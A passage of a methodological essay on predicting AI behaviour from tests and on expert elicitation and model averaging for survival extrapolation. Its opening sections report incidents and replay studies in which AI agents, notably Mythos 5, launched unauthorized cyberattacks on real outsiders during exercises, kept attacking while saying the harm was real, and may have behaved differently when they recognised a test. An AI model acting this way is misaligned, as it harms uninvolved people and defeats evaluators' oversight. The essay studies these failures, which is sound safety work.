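The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among Claude Mythos 5's 43. In the most serious one, the model tried to attack a software project whose maintainer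 had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

During the run, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. One explanation was that the model was honestly mistaken and would have stopped if it had known the truth. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run. In long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's work so far into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and replaced wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. Another AI model supplied the tool results, so nothing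 in the replay reached the internet.

The added information did not change how often Mythos 5 continued the attack. With all 16 additions, it continued in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

The researchers also asked the model directly about the situation. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. A questionnaire about right and wrong would therefore have made the model look good, even though it went on to attack. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often continued in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm a real person. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depended partly on the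 wording of the question. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

These replays don't show how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack, because they began when it was already about to carry one out. The instruction not to attack was also in the summary, whereas a user would normally put it in the original request, where it might have more effect.

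### A clean record can have different causes

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight AI models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it by permitted means. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

| AI model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
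|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
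| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but their results support different predictions. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see a way to do it, so its rate might not stay at zero if the task were easier. The measured rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because 153 of its 200 runs hit a length limit before the test was due to end.

GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the ranking was reversed in OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks. Both results could be right, because ordinary coding work rarely leaves an agent with no permitted way to finish, while each of these exercises began with permitted methods failing. Which model is safer may therefore depend on the use. Another possible explanation is that GPT-6 Astra recognized that the exercises were fake. In 89% of its runs, its output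 included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models.

### When the AI model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness weakens any prediction from tests because the test becomes a condition that real use doesn't share. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 by showing whole transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was evaluating its conduct, and for any reasoning about oversight.

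| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an evaluation of its conduct | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The 26.8% mostly reflects a single test, which made up about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming runs and had a rate of 44%. In 8 of the 15 scheming tests, the model never mentioned being evaluated.

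A model that doesn't mention being evaluated may still be able to tell that it is. In UK AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an evaluation in only 2% of runs, but it identified the purpose of the exercise in 45% when the researchers asked afterwards. Some of that 45% may come from the question itself, which prompts the model to think about something it had not considered while working.

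If evaluators could reliably tell when a model suspected a test, they could correct for it by reweighting the runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, suspects a test in 90% of them, and never misbehaves in those. All the misbehavior comes from the other 10% of runs, where the rate is 10%. Since suspicion is rare in real use, 10% is a better forecast than 1%. But if the model suspected a test every time, evaluators would have no runs from which to estimate its behavior in real use, and the correction would fail as it did for payments. The near-100% detection rates in the table suggest that evaluators could be close to this situation with many standard tests.

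Making tests more realistic avoids the problem if it works, and Deployment Simulation is the best evidence so far that this approach can work, at least for ordinary chat. UK AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model so often recognized the simulation. Excluding it avoided a misleading number, but if evaluators generally did the same, they would have the least evidence about the models best at recognizing tests. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity for signs that their stated beliefs differed from their internal state, and found only weak evidence of a difference.

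### Which way the error goes

If an AI model behaves better when it suspects a test than when it thinks nobody is watching, test results will be too favorable. Some evidence fits this pattern, though it may not always hold. Newer Claude models attacked less often in UK AISI's exercises than Mythos 5 did, but they also recognized much more often that the exercise was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the models had improved or had become better at noticing tests.

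Other evidence points in the opposite direction. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30%. But the two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If they would have held back in a real setting, the 30% overstates how often they would act this way outside a simulation. In one of the original incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that its target was real, although it continued in most reruns. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

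Some of the disagreement disappears if we separate two beliefs a model can have about a test. A model that thinks its target is fake may behave worse than it would in real use because it sees no one to harm, while a model that thinks someone is judging its conduct may behave better. Evaluators who record only that a model "knew it was a test" can't tell which way to adjust the result.

Both adjustments also rely on the model's stated belief being a cause of its behavior, which is doubtful for Mythos 5. Its attack rate didn't change when the replays made the target look more real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result by itself, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system than the model had been during the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in AI models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and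 all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model may have reached its belief because that belief allowed it to continue the task. In July, Anthropic explained the first three incidents by saying that Claude believed its targets were part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That is sensible for deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't justify using a rate measured in a simulation to predict the rate in real use. The recommendation is more urgent given a figure they cite from OpenAI, whose models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation 0.76% of the time in real internal use. At that rate, models would treat real systems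 as fake in about 7,600 of every million agent tasks.

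## Using expert judgment where the data run out

When several curves fit the data about equally well and no outside records favor one, analysts usually ask experts. Companies applying to NICE do this routinely, and most show clinicians a few fitted curves and ask which look plausible. In March 2025, Oakley and colleagues set out a more demanding method in Technical Support Document 26 (TSD 26). It uses structured expert elicitation, a set procedure in which experts state their judgments as probability distributions.

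### Why approving a curve is not enough

Suppose a company shows a clinician a curve on which 12% of patients are alive after ten years, and she says it looks reasonable. The company doesn't learn whether she would have said the same about 5% or 25%. The curve may also have shaped her answer through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number someone else has supplied.

Now suppose the expert answers before seeing any curve. She thinks ten-year survival is as likely to be above 15% as below it, with a 50% chance of being between 10% and 20%. The analyst can compare each candidate curve with her answer and include her uncertainty in the economic analysis.

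Clinicians may know how a disease and its treatment behave in the years after the trial data end. They also remember similar patients, though usually only ones on older treatments. Oakley and colleagues don't expect this knowledge to determine the survival curve, because experts may only be able to say with confidence whether survival will be nearer 10% or 1%.

### Preparing the experts

The organizers give every expert the same evidence dossier. It contains the trial's survival curve with confidence intervals, the number of patients still under observation at each point, the hazard in successive periods, life tables, and the main outside studies. It also compares the patients who started the trial with those still alive at the end, who may be younger or fitter. The organizers leave out fitted extrapolations to avoid anchoring the experts' estimates.

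Oakley and colleagues recommend choosing at least three experts for their knowledge of the disease, not of statistics. Experts who know the trial results can take part, since excluding them might leave no credible experts. Organizers should exclude those who have already seen extrapolated curves if enough other experts are available.

Training takes about two hours. The experts learn what a hazard is, how to express a belief as a probability, and how anchoring and overconfidence distort such beliefs. They then practice on a real trial whose later results the organizers have hidden. After the experts give their estimates, the organizers reveal what happened, and each expert can compare their range with the outcome.

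The organizers can also convert an expert's range into the number of observed patients that would support it. An expert who puts survival at 5%, and is 99% sure it lies between 3% and 7%, is claiming about as much knowledge as 948 patients would provide. If that expert has treated only 50 such patients, the range is probably too narrow.

### Choosing the time to ask about

At a minimum, the experts judge survival at a single time, T. To help separate the candidate curves, the organizers choose a T where the curves that fit the trial well are far apart but the experts can still make a judgment. If T comes too soon after the trial, the curves all give similar values, and the experts can do little more than continue the visible trend. If T is too late, nearly everyone has died under every curve, or the experts feel unable to answer. In an example based on a lung cancer trial, Oakley and colleagues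 fitted seven curves and found the widest gap just after day 250.

Asking experts about more time points may add little. Once they have judged survival at year 10, their answers for year 15 may reflect only how they think a smooth curve should look.

### From separate judgments to one distribution

Each expert first works alone and gives five numbers for survival at T: a lower limit, an upper limit, a median and two quartiles. The expert would suspect a mistake in any study that reported a value outside the limits. The median divides the range between the limits into two equally likely parts, and the quartiles divide each part in the same way. To check the numbers, the expert imagines winning a prize if the true value falls in a chosen quarter. If one quarter looks like a better bet than the others, the numbers need changing.

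Oakley and colleagues give this invented example:

| Survival at T | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Upper quartile | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| Median | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Lower quartile | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Lower limit | 0% | 8% | 7% |

The experts then meet. Before they discuss the numbers, a facilitator takes them through a hazard checklist, asking what could raise the hazard after the trial and then what could lower it. The list covers the patients, the disease and the treatment. For instance, the drug's effect might wear off, or the frailest patients might already have died. An expert who expects the hazard to fall should still name reasons why it could rise. The experts also say which direction they expect the hazard to move overall, and they don't have to agree.

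An optional scenario test then checks whether each expert's numbers match their views on the hazard. The organizers assume that the hazard stays constant from some time t* late in the trial, and calculate

S(T) = S(t*) · exp[−λ(T − t*)],

where λ is the hazard observed after t*. Because the trial gives only estimates of S(t*) and λ, the result is an interval. In the example it runs from 6% to 21%. Expert A allows for survival of 0%, which makes sense only if the hazard might rise. Expert C allows for 30%, which requires a falling hazard. If either of them thinks that such a change couldn't happen, they should revise their limit. Expert B's whole range lies inside the interval, so B gets no feedback, because a changing hazard could produce those values too.

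The group spends most of its time on serious disagreements, where one expert gives at least a 25% chance to values that another has ruled out. In the table, C gives a 25% chance to survival above 20%, while B considers anything above 15% implausible. The facilitator would ask B to explain that limit and C to respond. The gap between medians of 10% and 12% isn't worth discussing.

Finally, the experts agree on the probabilities that a "rational impartial observer" would hold after reading the dossier and hearing the discussion. Nobody has to give up their own view. If B and C still disagree, the observer would be more uncertain. The facilitator fits a distribution to these probabilities and tells the group what it implies, such as the level of survival that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded. The group can adjust the probabilities until it accepts the result.

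### Three steps for discarding curves

The analyst uses the experts' answers to reduce the number of candidate curves:

1. Discard curves that fit the trial data badly.
2. Discard curves whose hazard conflicts with the experts' views on how it will change.
3. Compare each remaining curve's 90% interval for survival at T with the experts' own. Discard curves with little or no overlap.

If more than one curve is left, Oakley and colleagues recommend reporting the cost-effectiveness result for each. They also warn against treating the median of the experts' distribution as the experts' answer, because that throws away the uncertainty the exercise was meant to capture.

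### SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's method

This procedure is a version of SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. Oakley and colleagues also accept other established methods, provided the organizers add the discussion of the hazard. Two of them differ from SHELF mainly in how they reach a single result:

| Method | What the experts do | How the organizers get one result |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Judge alone, then discuss | The group agrees on one distribution |
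| IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | Judge alone, discuss, then judge alone again | Average each number across experts |
| Cooke's method | Judge alone, and also answer test questions | Average the experts' distributions, with more weight for better scores |

Cooke's method scores experts on test questions whose answers the organizers know but the experts don't, and it gives more weight to experts who score well. Experts score well if their ranges are narrow and contain the true answer about as often as they should. For estimates of patient survival, the questions could come from published trials with the later years removed. The weights affect the combined estimate only if the experts' scores differ. A 2023 study by Willigers and colleagues used ten such questions, and the experts generally answered accurately.

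Fairly good evidence supports weighting experts by their performance on test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reanalyzed 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the results. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 studies on a score that combines calibration and narrowness. It gave much narrower distributions, but equal weighting gave better calibrated ones. Someone defending a safety claim might prefer equal weights, since an interval that is too narrow can leave out the dangerous outcome.

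Choosing experts by their record can have a similar effect. Oakley and colleagues cite two studies in which averaging the best few members of a large crowd gave better estimates than averaging everyone, though the estimates were single best guesses rather than distributions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the top ten AI forecasting programs was only 0.26 points per question behind professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 was 12.08 points behind.

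### How accurate clinicians have been

*Why TSD26 Matters* (Beale, Freeman and Porteous, November 2025) compares clinicians' past estimates with later trial results. Of 49 NICE appraisals of common cancers from 2020 to 2023, nine had both published estimates and later data. The clinicians were off by more than 5% at 13 of 26 time points, and 12 of those 13 estimates were too low.

If high and low errors were equally likely and the time points were independent, a split that uneven would happen about one time in 300. But the time points aren't independent, because clinicians who are too pessimistic about year three will probably be too pessimistic about year five. The study also covers only nine appraisals, which may not be typical. Companies had blacked out many other estimates, and investigators may be more willing to publish long-term results when a drug has done well. The study is reasonable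 evidence that clinicians underestimated survival in these appraisals, but it can't be used to reliably correct estimates in the next one.

The study also cannot show that structured elicitation would have done better, because it had no structured panels for comparison. In the appraisals that used expert opinion, companies mostly obtained it through telephone conferences and advisory boards.

Few companies have adopted structured elicitation. Forsyth (2025) found it in 4 of 35 cancer appraisals between October 2023 and October 2024. Thurgar, Hopmans Galofre and colleagues, in *Structured Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Estimates in NICE Appraisals*, reviewed appraisals from March 2025 to May 2026. Committees treated long-term survival as a major question in 47 of them, and companies used structured elicitation in 4 of those 47. These shares, 11% and 9%, give no sign that TSD 26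 increased its use. But the two reviews covered different kinds of appraisal, and 4 in 47 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%. Companies also probably prepared some of the later submissions before TSD 26 came out.

Only one of the 47 appraisals cited TSD 26. *Has the Introduction of NICE TSD26 Meaningfully Reduced Decision Uncertainty*, by Dean, Thackray and Reading, reports that the independent reviewers in that case called the elicitation robust and accepted three of the company's four survival curves. But the trial's data were already mature, so this was an easy test. Dean and colleagues think the time and money required have deterred companies from using TSD 26. *Informing Overall Survival Extrapolation in Health Technology Assessment Using Structured Expert Elicitation*, by Ren, Forsyth and colleagues, describes the practical difficulties of applying it to a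 lung cancer trial. They needed three online workshops for five experts, attendance varied, and the facilitators had to pass on the views of those who were absent.

### Panels that forecast AI progress

Forecasts about AI often resolve within a year or two, so their record is easier to check. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. This table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

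| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four failures are related, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Shifting every technology forecast toward faster progress would therefore have made some of them worse.

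Individual forecasters did no better over all the resolved questions than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the rule, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

Tournament participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions did not hold systematically different views about risks by 2100. Using Cooke's method to weight participants by their short-term scores would therefore have done little to settle their long-term disagreements. Nobody yet knows whether those scores predict long-term accuracy.

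The Institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed experts and superforecasters repeatedly since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, which a survey that asked only for best guesses would miss.

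When one LEAP round opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was an hour and a half. The panel forecast what the longest would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes, so about four fifths of the growth the panel expected by the end of the year had already appeared.

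One panel did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Judging by the reasons some respondents gave, one cause was that they considered how hard the benchmark was instead of extending its existing trend.

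Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This complicates recruiting a panel, because company insiders have the strongest financial interest in the answer but, on this evidence, have also been among the more accurate forecasters. The safest course is probably to include some insiders, publish their interests and record every panelist's judgments before the group meets.

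### Expert judgment in AI risk models

Other studies use experts to translate test results into a risk of harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used the IDEA method with cybersecurity experts, who were shown the hardest Cybench task that an imagined AI model could solve. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group with access to that model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. Repeating the question with harder tasks gives a curve that relates benchmark results to risk.

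*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same approach to whole attacks. One of its ransomware models has ten factors, each judged at five levels of AI capability, so every expert made 50 judgments. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Oakley and colleagues allow about 15 minutes for each quantity. At that pace, a single round would take more than 12 hours, and the 2025 study had two. It used nine experts, whom the researchers describe as a convenience sample.

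*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the general procedure, has facilitators focus the discussion on the estimates that differ most. As in TSD 26, the experts don't have to reach a consensus. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores using language models as the panel, which would make 50 questions much less of a burden. But it cites an earlier study in which AI ratings of future scenarios agreed only moderately with people's and had a positive bias.

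These risk estimates don't yet have a track record like the forecasting panels' record. Most of them describe what would happen if criminals had an AI model with certain abilities, and nobody counts attempted attacks in a way that would allow a direct comparison. The estimates are useful because they make the experts' assumptions explicit, but their accuracy is unknown.

### Applying TSD 26 to tasks of 100 hours

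Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often its newest AI model would complete software tasks that take people 100 hours. The model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 40 hours, and the developer has few results on longer tasks.

The organizers first have to define the quantity that the experts will estimate. It could be the share of tasks that this version of the model would complete in one run without human help, counting only tasks from a named collection that take a newly hired professional 80 to 125 hours. The organizers would also specify the model's tools and computing budget, and count cheating as failure. Careless wording can ruin the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported the answers to one question as the probability of a scenario, although the panelists had estimated a share of panelists, and the Institute later corrected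 this.

Next, they check that 100 hours is a good length to ask about. The table extends the three curves from the earlier two-hour example, with the same shapes but a 40-hour horizon:

| Task length | Exponential | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 35% | 41% | 42% |
| 100 hours | 18% | 30% | 32% |
| 180 hours | 4% | 18% | 22% |
| 400 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 13% |

The highest and lowest curves are furthest apart at about 180 hours, so that would be the better task length to ask about if the experts had watched agents attempt tasks that long. Their answer at 100 hours could still help distinguish a constant hazard from a falling one, but not the Weibull from the log-logistic.

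The dossier would contain:

- every result on tasks longer than eight hours, with the number of runs and whether anyone had timed people on the task or only estimated the time
- the success rate and hazard in successive bands of task length, with intervals
- a comparison of the longest tasks the model completes with those it fails
- results from running the same task several times
- transcripts of failed runs, marked at the first mistake the agent didn't correct
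- results from real workplaces, including disappointing ones
- people's own success rates on the same tasks, which are the nearest thing to a life table but set no limit on what an agent can do.

Results from the longest runs would probably influence the experts most. In the pilot study for METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters said that success on month-long research projects would make them expect faster AI progress. High scores on day-long tasks would not, because many of the participants already expected such scores.

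The dossier leaves out fitted curves, but nearly every AI expert has already seen METR's chart. Excluding everyone who has seen it would leave too few people for a panel, so the organizers would have to rely on training and on collecting individual judgments before any group discussion. For practice, they could show the experts Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than eight hours and ask how many of METR's 19 longer software tasks it had solved at least once. Anyone who remembers the answer would need a different case.

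In the hazard checklist, the tasks take the place of the patients, the course of the run replaces the disease, and the agent's tools replace the treatment:

| | Could raise the hazard on longer tasks | Could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | They need new ideas, or nobody can check the work until the end | They divide into separate parts, or software can check each part |
| The run | The agent builds on its own mistakes or forgets instructions | An agent that gets through the early stages has understood the task |
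| The tools | The computing budget runs out | Notes and automatic tests help the agent recover |

The first row is especially important because Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* separates out software tasks whose results are easy to check, and among those, the ones that also need no new ideas. If the named collection mixes these kinds, the experts should estimate the share of each before they give an overall figure. The facilitator should also remind them that the hazard can fall across a set of tasks just because the hard ones have already failed.

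The scenario test may not be much use here. Suppose the model completes 64% of 20-hour tasks and 50% of 40-hour tasks. If the hazard stays constant, each further 20 hours multiplies the success rate by 0.78, which gives 24% at 100 hours. But with 40 independent tasks at each length, the 95% interval for that estimate would run from about 6% to more than 50%, so only experts with very low or very high limits would get feedback. Oakley and colleagues advise leaving the test out when it can't give experts useful feedback.

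Each expert would then give five numbers, and the panel would agree on one distribution. Shifting that distribution upward because past panels on AI have usually guessed too low could easily make it less accurate. Those panels underestimated how fast new AI models would improve, while this question is about a model that already exists.

If the experts expect the hazard to keep falling, the developer can discard the exponential curve at the second step. Suppose their 90% interval for success on 100-hour tasks is 10% to 50%. The Weibull and log-logistic predictions, 30% and 32%, are both well inside that interval, so the third step removes neither curve. The developer would have to report both, and by 400 hours one gives twice the success rate of the other.

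## Combining several statistical models

When more than one curve remains plausible, an analyst can take a weighted average of their predictions. For an AI model with a two-hour horizon, the exponential curve predicts 0.4% success on 16-hour tasks, the Weibull 9% and the log-logistic 15%.

### The linear pool

The simplest method is the linear pool, a weighted average of the survival functions:

S(t) = w₁S₁(t) + w₂S₂(t) + w₃S₃(t)

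The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. With equal weights, the average at 16 hours is (0.4% + 9% + 15%)/3, or about 8%. The same formula can combine several experts' distributions.

If the weights are fixed, the highest curve dominates the average for long tasks. The log-logistic contributes 62% of the average at 16 hours and 83% at 40 hours. For much longer tasks, the average is a third of the log-logistic prediction.

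A logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. It takes the geometric mean of the three chances of success and of the three chances of failure, then rescales the two results so they add up to one. The result is about 4%, half the linear pool's figure. Cooney and White (2023), in *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, explain that a logarithmic pool treats a value as implausible if any one expert does, while a linear pool still gives it some weight. The linear pool is usually the better choice for a safety claim, because one optimistic curve can't cancel another curve's high estimate of the risk.

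### Weights from AIC and BIC

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) sets each weight to the probability that the curve is the true one, given the data:

wₖ ∝ p(Mₖ) · p(y | Mₖ)

Here p(Mₖ) is the probability the analyst gave curve k before seeing the data, and p(y | Mₖ) is the probability of the data under that curve, averaged over the plausible values of its parameters. That average is hard to calculate, but BIC approximates −2 times its logarithm. If all the curves start out equally probable, the weights are therefore

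wₖ ∝ exp(−ΔBICₖ/2),

where ΔBICₖ is the curve's BIC minus the lowest BIC in the set. Suppose the three curves have these scores:

| Curve | Success at 16 hours | ΔBIC | exp(−ΔBIC/2) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.4% | 10 | 0.007 | 0.4% |
| Weibull | 9% | 1 | 0.607 | 37.6% |
| Log-logistic | 15% | 0 | 1 | 62.0% |

The average is now 0.0% + 3.4% + 9.3%, or about 13%. If the Weibull and log-logistic swapped scores, it would be about 11%. That swap is quite possible because neither curve was clearly better in Hamilton's reanalysis.

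These weights depend entirely on tasks inside the tested range. Suppose the scores are based on 200 tasks, all shorter than four hours, and the evaluator adds 1,800 more of the same kind. The Weibull and log-logistic have the same number of parameters, so the gap between their scores depends only on fit and should grow about tenfold, from 1 to 10. The Weibull's weight would fall below 1% and the average would rise to 15%, although nobody had tried a 16-hour task. BMA assumes that one of the three curves is true at every length, and the change would be reasonable if that were so. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) points out that even if none of the curves is true, BMA ends up putting all its weight on one of them as the data accumulate. That curve is the one closest to the truth where the data are, but it may be far from the truth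 elsewhere.

Replacing BIC with AIC in the formula gives weights designed to predict new data from the same source, without assuming that any curve is true. The choice of weights can matter a great deal. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (Jackson, Thompson and Sharples, 2009) compared two operations for a swelling in the body's main artery. The trial had followed patients for three years on average, but the economic model covered their lifetimes. Three effects on death rates were in doubt, and including or omitting each one gave eight statistical models. The probability that the newer operation was cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY was 1.1% with all three effects and 52% with none.

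Averaging over all eight models gave 6.9% with AIC weights and 35% with BIC weights. The results differ because BIC has a larger penalty for each extra parameter, 6.9 points with about 1,000 patients. Jackson and colleagues preferred AIC because they thought the causes of death in these patients were too complex for any of the models to be true. They also noted that AIC weights are equivalent to BIC weights with unequal starting probabilities. With 1,000 patients, a model with two parameters would start at 92% and a model with one at 8%.

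The average also depends on which candidate models are included. A log-normal curve with the same horizon and slope predicts 14% success at 16 hours, almost the same as the log-logistic. Adding it raises the equally weighted average from 8% to 10% without any new evidence. Jackson and colleagues therefore repeat the statistician David Draper's advice to choose candidates that the data support reasonably well but that make different predictions. *The use of registry data to extrapolate overall survival results* (2019) proposes averaging just a log-normal and a log-logistic curve. These two curves can be so similar that their average represents very little of the uncertainty about the tail.

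### Weights from held-out results

Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined prediction most accurate on results left out of the fitting. The analyst removes result yᵢ, refits every curve, and records the probability p₋ᵢ(yᵢ | Mₖ) that curve k gave to that result. After doing this for all n results, the analyst finds the weights that maximize

(1/n) Σᵢ ln[Σₖ wₖ p₋ᵢ(yᵢ | Mₖ)].

Suppose curve A gave a probability of 80% to what happened on 60 of 100 tasks and 20% on the other 40, while curve B did the reverse. Stacking gives A a weight of two thirds and B one third, because each is useful on some tasks. If the probabilities are about the same when the curves are fitted to all the data, and the curves have equally many parameters, BIC weights favor A by 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. BIC weights compare how likely each curve is to be the single true one, so they can heavily favor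 one curve even when a mixture would predict better.

Stacking can work even if none of the candidate curves is true, but it assumes that the held-out results resemble the ones to be predicted. Randomly chosen results from tasks under four hours don't resemble results from 16-hour tasks. An evaluator could instead fit the curves to tasks under one hour and choose the weights by how well they predict tasks of one to four hours. This at least favors curves that extrapolate well, though the curve that extrapolates best from one hour to four may not do so from four to 16.

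Forecasters in other fields can often choose weights better because they can compare past forecasts with what happened. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes estimating weights from such comparisons, or giving two forecasts half the weight each. An evaluator who has never seen results on 16-hour tasks can only use equal weights.

### Averages checked against the truth

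In *Bayesian Solutions for Handling Uncertainty in Survival Extrapolation*, Negrín, Nam and Briggs (2017) tested model averaging on a comparison of two artificial hips, the Charnley and the Spectron. They fitted a wide variety of curves to eight years of registry data on how long patients went without needing a repeat operation. All the curves gave similar results for those eight years but differed afterwards. They also added an optimistic and a skeptical version, in case the curve's parameters changed over time, and gave all three versions equal weight. They then repeated the analysis with 16 years of data.

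| Analysis | Probability that the Spectron was cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY |
|---|---|
| Best-fitting curve, 8 years of data | 100% |
| Averaged curves, 8 years of data | 93% |
| 16 years of data | 0% |

Averaging helped because it gave a 7% probability to the answer that turned out to be right. But a health service would have made the same wrong decision whether the wrong answer had a probability of 93% or 100%. This single case shows that even a deliberately widened set of curves can give too little probability to what happens later.

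In *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment Using Model Averaging*, Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard (2021) tested averaging on their earlier simulations, which had 12 scenarios with 10,000 trials each. They discarded any curve whose average survival was more than 25% from the true value, then compared ways of choosing or combining the rest. A plain average of the remaining curves had the lowest mean squared error in 9 of the 12 scenarios.

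BIC weights did worse than the plain average in most scenarios because they often gave one curve most of the weight. With two curves, a BIC gap of five points gives the better one 92.4% of the weight. Equally weighting every curve within six or ten BIC points of the best gave a lower error than BIC weights in eight or nine scenarios. BIC weights did best mainly when the true hazard was constant, and in those cases choosing the curve with the best BIC would usually have picked the right one.

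The discarding step makes these results look better than they would in practice, because a real analyst doesn't know the true average and so can't discard curves for being far from it. When Gallacher and colleagues centered the 25% range on a figure that was 10% too high or too low, averaging was still at least as good as the best single choice in the scenarios with a changing hazard, but worse when the hazard was constant. Without discarding, averaging reduced the squared error in most scenarios but did not reduce bias. As in the earlier study, the true curve was always one of the candidates. In 2021, the researchers knew of no NICE appraisal that had used BMA.

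### Weights from outside the tested range

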